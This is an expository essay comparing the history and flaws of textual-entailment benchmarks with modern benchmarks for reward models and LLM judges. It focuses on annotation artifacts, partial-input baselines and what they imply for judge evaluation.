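# What the Rise and Saturation of Entailment Benchmarks Foretells for AI Judge Evaluation

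## What entailment benchmarks and judge benchmarks ask, and how they are built

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that developers use to compare language systems. Entailment benchmarks test whether a system can tell if one text follows from another, and they were a standard measure of language understanding from 2005 to about 2020. Judge benchmarks test whether a system can tell a better response to a request from a worse one, and developers now use them to rank the models that grade other models. Researchers found cues in the entailment data that gave away answers, the best systems scored as high as the tests could usefully measure, and new tests replaced them. Judge benchmarks are similar enough to raise the question of whether they will have the same problems, and answering it requires knowing what each kind of test contains and who wrote it.

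FraCaS, a set of about 350 problems that linguists wrote by hand and finished in 1996, was a precursor to later entailment benchmarks. The main history of these benchmarks begins in 2005, when PASCAL, a European research network, held the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, counts eight rounds up to 2013. Two far larger datasets followed, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015 and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI), released in 2017 and formally published in 2018. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, then made entailment part of a general score for language models.

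Judge benchmarks have a shorter history, starting in 2023 with MT-Bench, which compared language models' verdicts with people's. RewardBench and *JudgeBench* both appeared in 2024. *JudgeBench* is a set of difficult response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to the first RewardBench.

### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

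Every entailment item pairs a premise, which the system takes as given, with a hypothesis. The label *entailment* means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, *contradiction* means that it is false, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves the matter open. To teach these labels to the workers who wrote SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) used one photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may be fully grown and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because dogs cannot run and sit at once.

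The task goes by two names, recognising textual entailment (RTE) and natural language inference (NLI), which many papers treat as synonyms. Its standard is looser than the one in formal linguistics, where a sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. The RTE organisers relied on what people would typically infer with ordinary background knowledge, and they counted very probable inferences as true. One of their premises mentioned a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair True, even though he could have died of his wounds in 1994.

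This small task mattered because many larger ones seemed to depend on it. A question-answering program has to check that a passage supports the proposed answer, and a summariser has to drop sentences that others already imply. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave another reason in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, which introduced MultiNLI. A translation system has to understand language and also solve a second hard problem, so a poor result does not show where it failed. They argued that an entailment system needs little beyond the meanings of the two sentences, though that includes quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity. On this view, a score on sentence pairs could serve as a measure of understanding in general.

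### The PASCAL challenges: small sets from working applications

PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describes how annotators collected pairs in seven settings: information retrieval, comparable news stories, reading comprehension, question answering, information extraction, machine translation and paraphrasing. For question answering, an annotator asked an online system a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and used a passage it returned, "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague", as the premise. Combining the question and answer gave the hypothesis that Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister. The same procedures also produced False pairs. In the paraphrase setting, for example, a program proposed rewordings of a news sentence, and a bad rewording made a False pair.

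This first challenge had only two labels, True and False, in equal numbers, so guessing would score 50%. A second judge labelled every pair without seeing the original context. The two judges agreed on roughly 80% of pairs, and the organisers threw out the rest. One organiser then removed another group, about 13% of the original pairs, because they looked controversial. That left 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test.

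The filtering produced reliable labels. Three participating teams independently labelled parts of the data and matched the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. But the filtering also made the test a selection of clear cases, and the organisers warned that scores on it would not directly predict performance in any particular application. They had also tried to stop word overlap from giving away the answer, but later noticed that the annotators had overcorrected, so that False pairs outnumbered True ones when overlap was very high. Most systems scored between 50% and 60%. A simple program that measured only word overlap, run outside the competition, scored 56.8%.

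Later rounds relied more on the output of real systems. Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues drew most of their pairs from such output to make them more realistic in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) did the same with 1,600 pairs from four applications in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. In their information-extraction setting, correct extractions became positive pairs and incorrect ones became negative pairs. Three annotators judged each pair, and 19.2% of the candidate test pairs were discarded because the annotators disagreed. The best system reached 80% accuracy, while most scored between 59% and 66%. A pilot task that year split the negative answers into NO, for hypotheses the text contradicts, and UNKNOWN, for those it leaves open. SNLI later used the same three-way division.

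### SNLI and MultiNLI: one hypothesis per label

The RTE sets had only hundreds of training pairs, too few for neural networks. Bowman and colleagues therefore hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a caption from an existing collection, Flickr30k, without the photo. The worker then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Each original caption served as a premise with one hypothesis per label, so the labels were balanced. The dataset has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing.

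The photo also eased the old problem of deciding whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Assuming that any two sentences describe the same event would settle that case, but it would also imply, absurdly, that the news of a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a remark about having a sandwich for lunch. A single imagined photo gave the worker one scene for both sentences, which removed most of these doubts.

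For about a tenth of the pairs, the researchers collected four more labels, which made five votes with the writer's own. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the official answer. About 98% of the checked pairs received a gold label. All five votes agreed in 58% of them, and the majority overruled the writer in 6.8%. After catching some workers guessing at random in an early batch, the researchers restricted this labeling to about 30 people they trusted.

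These labellers read the premise and hypothesis together, so their votes could confirm that a label was right, but not that a system would need both sentences to find it. Later work on SNLI found that the hypothesis alone is often enough.

Williams and colleagues had other concerns about SNLI. Its photo captions describe concrete scenes, so they seldom involve time, belief or possibility, and by 2017 the best systems were within a few percentage points of human accuracy. MultiNLI used the same collection method but took its premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. The 387 annotators again wrote one sentence for each label. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs, with 392,702 for training and 20,000 each for development and testing. Validation followed the SNLI procedure and gave nearly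 the same result, with unanimous votes on 58.2% of the pairs.

Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. Test items from those five form the *matched* set, and items from the other five form the *mismatched* set, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of text. ESIM, a neural model then close to the best on SNLI, scored 86.7% on that benchmark. When trained and tested on MultiNLI, it scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. MultiNLI was clearly harder, but the change of genre barely lowered the model's score. The premises in the two sets come from different sources, but the same organised group of workers wrote the hypotheses for both, following closely related instructions.

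### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Judge benchmarks exist because developers of language models need graders. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to be useful and safe in a stage called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, describes the steps. People read a prompt (a question or task) and choose between two or more responses. Each choice becomes a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. To make a reward model, developers copy the language model, commonly add a final layer that outputs one number, and train the copy on the triples. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores.

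The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, including matches between sports teams. If response A has the score a and response B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e^2 is about 7.39 and e^1 is about 2.72, and dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives A a probability of about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73, because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 0.50, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

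Training uses the same formula to infer scores from observed choices. The penalty for each triple is log(1 + e^(b − a)), where a is now the score of the chosen response and b is the score of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1, and about 1.31 if it trails by 1. Lowering the average penalty over many triples pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected ones down. A single score still has no meaning on its own, because adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

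Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses. The ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model then serves as an implicit score. Lambert and colleagues therefore rank DPO models alongside ordinary reward models.

According to Malik and colleagues, reward models provide the training target in areas including instruction following, reasoning and safety. They can also improve a system without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward score.

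### LLM judges and how MT-Bench compared them with people

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares responses, usually in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three arrangements. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the instructions, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading can miss small differences between answers.

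Current practice still follows this pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats, including single-response scoring and pairwise comparison. In its sample instructions for the first, the judge is asked to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For the second, the judge is asked to answer A, B or C, with C for a tie. LLM judges now also have more uses. *FairJudge* (2026) treats them as tools for both evaluating models and training them on preferences, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares judges' grades for an agent's full sequence of actions with human annotations.

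Reward models and pairwise judges differ in procedure. A reward model scores each response on its own, as *JudgeBench* points out, whereas a pairwise judge reads two responses together. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that language models can act as generative reward models, so a single system may serve as both judge and reward model.

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to test whether a model's verdicts could replace human ones. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics, coding and roleplay, and gave each question a follow-up. In one example, models had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence started with the letter A. Six models answered, ranging from the small LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, the strongest. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers, and LLM judges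 compared answers to the same questions. Because the LLM judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

Agreement here is the probability that two randomly drawn judges give the same verdict on a randomly drawn question. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn votes, and people agreed with one another on 81%. The 85% covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. On the second turn, again with ties included, people agreed with one another slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 agreed with them (66%).

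Excluding ties, agreement was about 70% when two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better, so the overall figure also depends on how unequal the six models were. A second test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own questions, rather than prepared ones, to two anonymous models and voted for one of the answers. In a sample of about 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, excluding ties.

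### How the first RewardBench assembled its triples

MT-Bench's labels are votes, so it has no answer key. RewardBench, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) calls the first benchmark for RLHF reward models, has one fixed label for each item. It consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, although under the Bradley-Terry formula the first gives the chosen response about a 50% probability of being preferred and the second nearly 100%.

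Lambert and colleagues took most of their prompts from existing datasets. For every prompt they needed a plainly worse response, which they found or made in a different way for each section.

- **Chat** (358 items) mostly sets a strong model against a weak one. In the easiest subset the chosen responses come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker system. Another subset pairs two models whose answers have almost the same average length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters.
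- **Chat Hard** (456 items) draws mainly on LLMBar, a collection that includes trick questions for LLM judges. Some rejected responses answer a neighbouring question from the same dataset. Others answer a similar question that GPT-4 made up, or come from GPT-4 under instructions to be unhelpful.
- **Safety** (740 items) covers both refusing and complying. For dangerous or offensive requests the chosen response is a refusal by GPT-3.5, and the rejected one comes from a model without the usual safety training. For harmless requests that contain alarming words, the labels run the other way and the refusal is the rejected response. Where none of the models had refused, the researchers inserted a stock sentence of apology.
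- **Reasoning** (1,431 items) pairs working code with buggy code in six programming languages, often with a difference of only one or two tokens, the word fragments that models process. Its mathematics items pair a reference solution with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4.

A further section, with half the weight of the others in the overall score, reuses about 17,000 comparisons from older preference datasets.

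The researchers checked RewardBench's pairs by hand or took them from sets that others had already checked. Their guidelines told reviewers not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would make the test artificially easy. The checking mattered most for the 105 items from MT-Bench, because GPT-4's grades determined how these were first sorted. An answer graded 10 became the chosen response and an answer graded 1 the rejected one, with narrower gaps in the harder subsets. Reviewers discarded about a tenth of these pairs. They approved the remaining labels, but an LLM judge had proposed them, and LLM judges are among the systems that RewardBench ranks.

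### The shape the two tests share

An SNLI item consists of two sentences and has three possible labels. A RewardBench item consists of a prompt and two responses, and its result depends only on which response scores higher. Each benchmark uses a few texts and a single label per item to represent a broad ability (understanding language for SNLI, recognising a good response for RewardBench) and reports the percentage of correct labels.

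Many of the false or inferior texts were also written only for the test. SNLI workers wrote false captions and GPT-4 wrote unhelpful answers because their instructions required it. This is not true of every entailment or judge benchmark. Many negative pairs in the later RTE rounds began as errors made by working systems, and the losing answers in MT-Bench were the models' ordinary replies.

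## Answers that can be guessed from part of the input

SNLI's workers wrote every false hypothesis on instruction, and people who write hundreds of sentences under one instruction fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the resulting patterns *annotation artifacts*. An artifact comes from the way people or programs made the data, and it lets a system predict the label without the reasoning that the task should require. If workers often produce a contradiction by adding "not", a system can score well by looking for "not".

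A dataset can contain an artifact even when every label is correct. "Nobody is outside" contradicts a caption about children playing in a garden, so a reviewer who checks that pair will rightly approve it. The artifact is only visible across the whole dataset, where "nobody" appears far more often in contradictions than in other hypotheses. Artifacts also differ from contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers end up in a model's training data. New items remove the advantage of contamination because the model can't recall their answers, but an artifact still helps if people write the new items in the same way.

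Researchers look for artifacts with a partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives only part of each input. For entailment, they usually withhold the premise. The hypothesis "A man is asleep" may be true, false or undetermined depending on the premise, so a classifier without premises should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Any accuracy above that level must come from information in the hypotheses.

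### Two-thirds of SNLI without a premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs, on hypotheses and labels alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against about 35% for the most common label. Two other simple classifiers gave similar results. Cues learned from the matched set's five genres worked almost as well on the mismatched set's other five, which fits the fact that one group of workers wrote the hypotheses for both sets.

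To find the words responsible, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding the word and the label together. The denominator is the probability expected if the two were unrelated. A PMI of zero means that the word gives no information about the label, and a positive value means that the label is more likely when the word is present. Suppose that the three labels are equally common and that a word occurs 3,000 times, 2,640 of them (88%) in contradictions, compared with 33% for hypotheses in general. Its PMI with that label is the natural logarithm of 0.88 divided by 0.333, or about 0.97.

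Rare words can distort this measure. A word that occurs three times, each time in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.10, even though that pattern may be a coincidence. The researchers therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. The rare word's share of contradictions then becomes 103 out of 303 and its PMI falls to 0.02, while the common word still has a PMI of 0.91.

The top words in the resulting lists suggest that workers took shortcuts. In SNLI, general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are more common in entailed hypotheses, where they replace the caption's "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Neutral hypotheses add plausible details, often an adjective like "tall" or a reason or purpose. "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" are more common in contradictions. A sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes, and "cat" is probably on the list because so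 many of the photos show dogs. No single word is enough to classify many of the hypotheses. "Because" is one of the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis in MultiNLI, but only 4.1% of neutral hypotheses contain it.

Some of these habits may come from the guidelines, whose example was the caption about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", replaces the dogs with animals and the field with the outdoors, and drops the number. Its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Workers made the same changes to thousands of other captions. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably prompted these changes, though only a comparison with workers who read a different example could confirm it.

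Hypothesis length also helped predict the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Annotators can easily write an entailed hypothesis by cutting words from the caption, and a neutral one by adding a detail that might be true.

### Easy items, hard items and the premise

The researchers then split each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it had not. They trained three high-performing entailment models on the ordinary data, with both sentences present, and scored them on each part. DIIN, the best of the three, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The other two scored 69.4% and 71.3% on the hard items. On matched MultiNLI, DIIN scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard items.

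Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress and that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The split supports the conclusion about progress better than the one about artifacts. All three models lost accuracy on the hard items, as they would if they used cues that are missing or point to the wrong label there. But an item can also be hard because its label is wrong or its wording is odd. And fastText scores zero on the hard items by definition, so DIIN's 72.7% on them must come from something fastText lacked, presumably in good part the premise.

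Deleting the easy items would not repair a dataset. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a cue for those labels. Deletion would also remove real inferences, such as inferring "animal" from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing each pattern across the labels so that it no longer predicts any of them.

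### Ten datasets with the premise removed

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
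|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from older annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
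| ADD-1 | One adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced with a possible referent | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The network's relative gain over always guessing the most common label was by far the largest on datasets where workers wrote hypotheses for a given label. On SNLI, it doubled that baseline's score. This suggests that writing hypotheses for a given label makes the label easier to guess, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the table has only two such datasets and shows no clear trend among the other eight.

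The gains on SPR and FN+ have different explanations. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label without a premise because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. The network had learned a fact about the world, which Poliak and colleagues considered a different kind of bias from a quirk of the data. FN+ does have a quirk, in that bad grammar often gives away the answer. This came from the way its makers produced false hypotheses, not from any worker's writing habits. They swapped in a word that does not fit, which often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

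### Language models leave stronger cues than people

Text written by language models can also contain artifacts, which matters for judge benchmarks because models wrote most of the responses in them. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises, using SNLI's original instructions. They trained classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

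The models repeated themselves more than people had. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Many of the words that gave away the label also came straight from the instructions. "Couch", which appears in the guidelines' example of a contradiction, signalled contradiction both in Mistral's hypotheses and in SNLI, where 81% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. That gives some support to the idea that the example had shaped the human workers' writing.

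Correct labels did not prevent the leak. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so GPT-4's set had the worst leak even though its labels were at least as good as SNLI's. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on other human ones (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated habits that people already had. SNLI may also have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers had hoped to investigate this with models whose training data are public, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

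New datasets made by people and programs also had this problem. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested ten entailment datasets, several of them designed to reduce such leaks. On every one, a model that saw only one of the two sentences was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On a version of SNLI that other researchers had generated to remove its biases, a model given only the hypothesis still reached 65.3% accuracy, 29.8 points above always guessing the most common label. Among the newer datasets, the advantage from seeing one sentence was smallest, at most 8 points, on one that included edited counterparts of existing items.

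One of the ten, XNLI, consists of MultiNLI test items that people translated into other languages. A hypothesis-only model trained on the English data scored 55.0% on the translations, while always guessing the most common label would score 33.3%. None of the English words were left, so the cues must lie partly in what workers chose to say, such as a negation, which is preserved when the sentence is translated into French.

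### Whether models with the full input use the cue

The success of a hypothesis-only classifier proves that a cue exists, but a model given both sentences may not rely on that cue, because it could reach the same answers by comparing the sentences. DIIN's score on the hard SNLI items shows that full models did more than fastText.

For more direct evidence, Saxon and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, one on both sentences and another on only one, and measured how strongly each word influenced each model's output. The more a dataset's answers could be guessed from one sentence, the more the two models tended to depend on the same words (a correlation of 0.57). The researchers took this as a sign that models trained on both sentences do exploit the cues. The evidence is moderate because it compares whole datasets and does not show how removing a cue would affect a given verdict.

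Their results also include a contrasting case, in which the two models had similar scores but often got different items right. ANLI is a dataset whose workers tried to write hypotheses that a current model would get wrong. In its third round, the hypothesis-only model scored 48.1% and the full model 49.8%. Both were right on only about 27% of the items, close to the 24% expected if their correct answers were independent. Nearly half of the full model's correct answers were on items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, so the full model cannot simply have been following the same cues.

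Even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on a dataset, the dataset may also reward shortcuts that the classifier can't detect. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. This overlap is a strong cue for entailment, but detecting it requires both sentences.

Flaws in a test and flaws in a model therefore need separate experiments. Researchers can train a new classifier on part of the input to find out whether the test contains a usable cue. They can then remove or replace part of a finished model's input to see whether the model depends on that part. A judge may earn its score without using a cue that is present in the benchmark, but the score alone cannot prove this. A judge may also have a bad habit that a benchmark never exposes because nothing in the benchmark penalises it.

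### What a response reveals without its prompt

The hypothesis-only test can be adapted to a judge benchmark by hiding the prompt and trying to pick the chosen response from the responses alone. Scoring above the 50% expected from guessing is weaker evidence of a flaw here than beating the most common label is in SNLI, because part of what makes a response good is visible in the response itself. A solution containing the line 7 × 8 = 54 has an error whatever the question was, and a rambling answer is usually worse than a clear one. Similarly, SPR's claim about sentient campaigns can be recognized as false without any premise. A response-only score is worrying to the extent that it comes from features unrelated to quality, like the broken grammar in FN+.

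RewardBench also has no training set of its own, whereas fastText learned SNLI's cues from half a million labelled examples. A reward model acquires its preferences elsewhere, so a cue in RewardBench raises the model's score only if those preferences happen to match the cue, and lowers it if they do not.

The safety section of RewardBench includes both dangerous requests and harmless requests with alarming words, so a judge that always preferred refusals would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. This only partly balances the cue, because a rejected response that contains harmful instructions reveals what kind of request it answers. A classifier could learn to prefer refusals over harmful text, and helpful answers over refusals, without reading the prompt.

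RewardBench's mathematics items have no such balance. Lambert and colleagues took the incorrect solutions from PRM800K, an existing collection whose answers are formatted differently from those in the reference solutions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that the chosen solutions put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". Anyone who knew this could pick the right solution without doing the mathematics. Wang and colleagues give such artifacts as one reason they no longer use RewardBench to compare the strongest reward models.

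*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a set of mathematical language models and reward models, notes that human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why accuracy on these items exceeds 95%. It points to RewardMath, a later test in which GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions so that both the correct and incorrect ones are machine-written. Each problem there has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, and most reward models picked the correct one about 30% of the time or less.

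That drop overstates the effect of style, because ranking the correct solution above nine wrong ones is harder than ranking it above one. A reward model that ranks the correct solution above any given wrong one 95% of the time would rank it above all nine about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The remaining fall, from 63% to 30%, may come partly from matching the style of the solutions and partly from more convincing wrong answers. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, and neither result shows how many reward models were following the layout of the original items.

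### Reward models that rank solutions without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the judges themselves, using reward models that estimate the probability that a mathematical solution is correct. They recorded how often the solution selected by best-of-N sampling was right, averaged over four sets of problems. They then repeated the scoring with the question deleted, and again with the questions shuffled so that each solution appeared under the wrong question.

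| Solution writer and reward model | No reward model | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring step by step, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

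In the first row, deleting the question removed 0.4 of the 2.1 points that the reward model had added. Because that gain was small to begin with, the small drop does not show that the question is almost irrelevant. When the same reward model chose among four solutions instead of sixteen, deletion halved its contribution, from 1.8 points to 0.9. Differences this small may also be partly noise, since the best-of-16 score on MATH500, one of the four problem sets, rose slightly when the question was deleted.

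The Llama rows are more informative because the reward models added much more there. The one that scored whole solutions improved on the unaided writer by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it. Keeping about 70% of the benefit without the question is substantial, though the three-point loss is not negligible.

Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models mainly check whether a solution is internally consistent, and depend less on understanding the problem than people had assumed. The final column of the table limits that conclusion. When given the wrong question, both Llama reward models chose worse solutions than the writer produced without any selection. Altering the numbers in a question also changed the scores more than deleting the question did. The reward models evidently do use a question when there is one, just as an entailment model may use a premise it could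 often do without.

The question also adds little for two innocent reasons. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions of its problem, so deleting the question leaves much of its content in the solution. All the candidates are also attempts at the same problem, so a judge rarely has to detect an answer to a different one.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, report a result that fits this explanation. They trained a program to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response, and used the reconstruction error to measure how well the response fits the prompt. On 300 pairs from an older preference dataset and from the mathematics and safety parts of RewardBench 2, the better-fitting response was the preferred one only about half the time, so fit to the prompt, at least by this measure,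 barely predicted the choices of people or benchmark makers.

The same measure also helped with irrelevant differences in style. When Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite chosen responses in a different style with the same content, the measure favoured the original in up to 87.7% of cases. Adding it as an extra term when training a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. On safety items, a proper refusal can look off-topic because it contains little about the request, so the researchers turned the extra term off when the chosen response fitted the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

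### Style-only classifiers on a judge benchmark

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran a response-only test on their own judge benchmark. Each of its 2,830 items has a question, a record of the user's earlier questions, and two responses written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model received a list of points the user wanted covered when it wrote the chosen response, and instructions to avoid those points when it wrote the rejected one. This procedure is close to SNLI's, with a language model in place of the worker, and the researchers knew it could leave stylistic traces.

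Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on four-fifths of the users and tested them on the rest. One classifier received only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no content. The other received five measurements, including length, average sentence length and the density of punctuation. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 65.0% across three subject areas, where guessing gives 50%. They concluded that style alone cannot reliably separate the responses, and that the benchmark has no stylistic shortcut worth exploiting.

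The figures support a weaker conclusion. An accuracy of 65% is far below what hypothesis-only classifiers reach on model-written entailment data, but it is well above chance and close to what many reward models achieve on the same benchmark. On arts and entertainment questions, 9 of the 17 general-purpose reward models that the researchers tested scored below the function-word classifier's 65.0%. The comparison is rough, because the classifier, unlike the reward models, was trained on other items from the benchmark, and it was tested on only a fifth of the users. Even so, if a classifier that uses only punctuation and function words can match a reward model, the benchmark leaves little room to tell good reward models from mediocre ones.

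Gururangan and colleagues also let fastText use every word in the hypothesis, whereas Ma and colleagues deliberately excluded content from what their classifiers could use. A classifier given the full text of the responses might do better, so 65% is a lower limit on how often the answer can be guessed from the responses alone.

In a second check, the researchers had another language model paraphrase every response, keeping the meaning but changing vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. If the models had been relying on particular phrases, paraphrasing should have lowered their accuracy more. Style may therefore be a usable cue in this benchmark that these six models largely do not use. They could still be responding to features that survive a paraphrase, such as how much detail a response contains.

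A judge can also guess some of the benchmark's answers from a different part of the input. The benchmark is meant to test whether a judge can tell what a particular user wants, but in the main test the researchers gave the reward models no information about the user. The best of them still reached 75.94% in one subject area. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the user's actual list of wanted points, so the labels are consistent and the missing information matters. Ma and colleagues attribute the high score without this information to an overlap between personal and general preferences. For example, a user who asks about a conflict with a supervisor wants advice about talking to the supervisor, as most people would.

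Their human ratings suggest another reason. The rejected responses were meant to be as good in general as the chosen ones. Raters did score them well for helpfulness, between 4.30 and 4.55 out of 5, but scored the chosen ones higher, between 4.89 and 4.97. A judge could often pick the chosen response just by preferring the more helpful one, so its correct picks would be poor evidence that it understands individual users.

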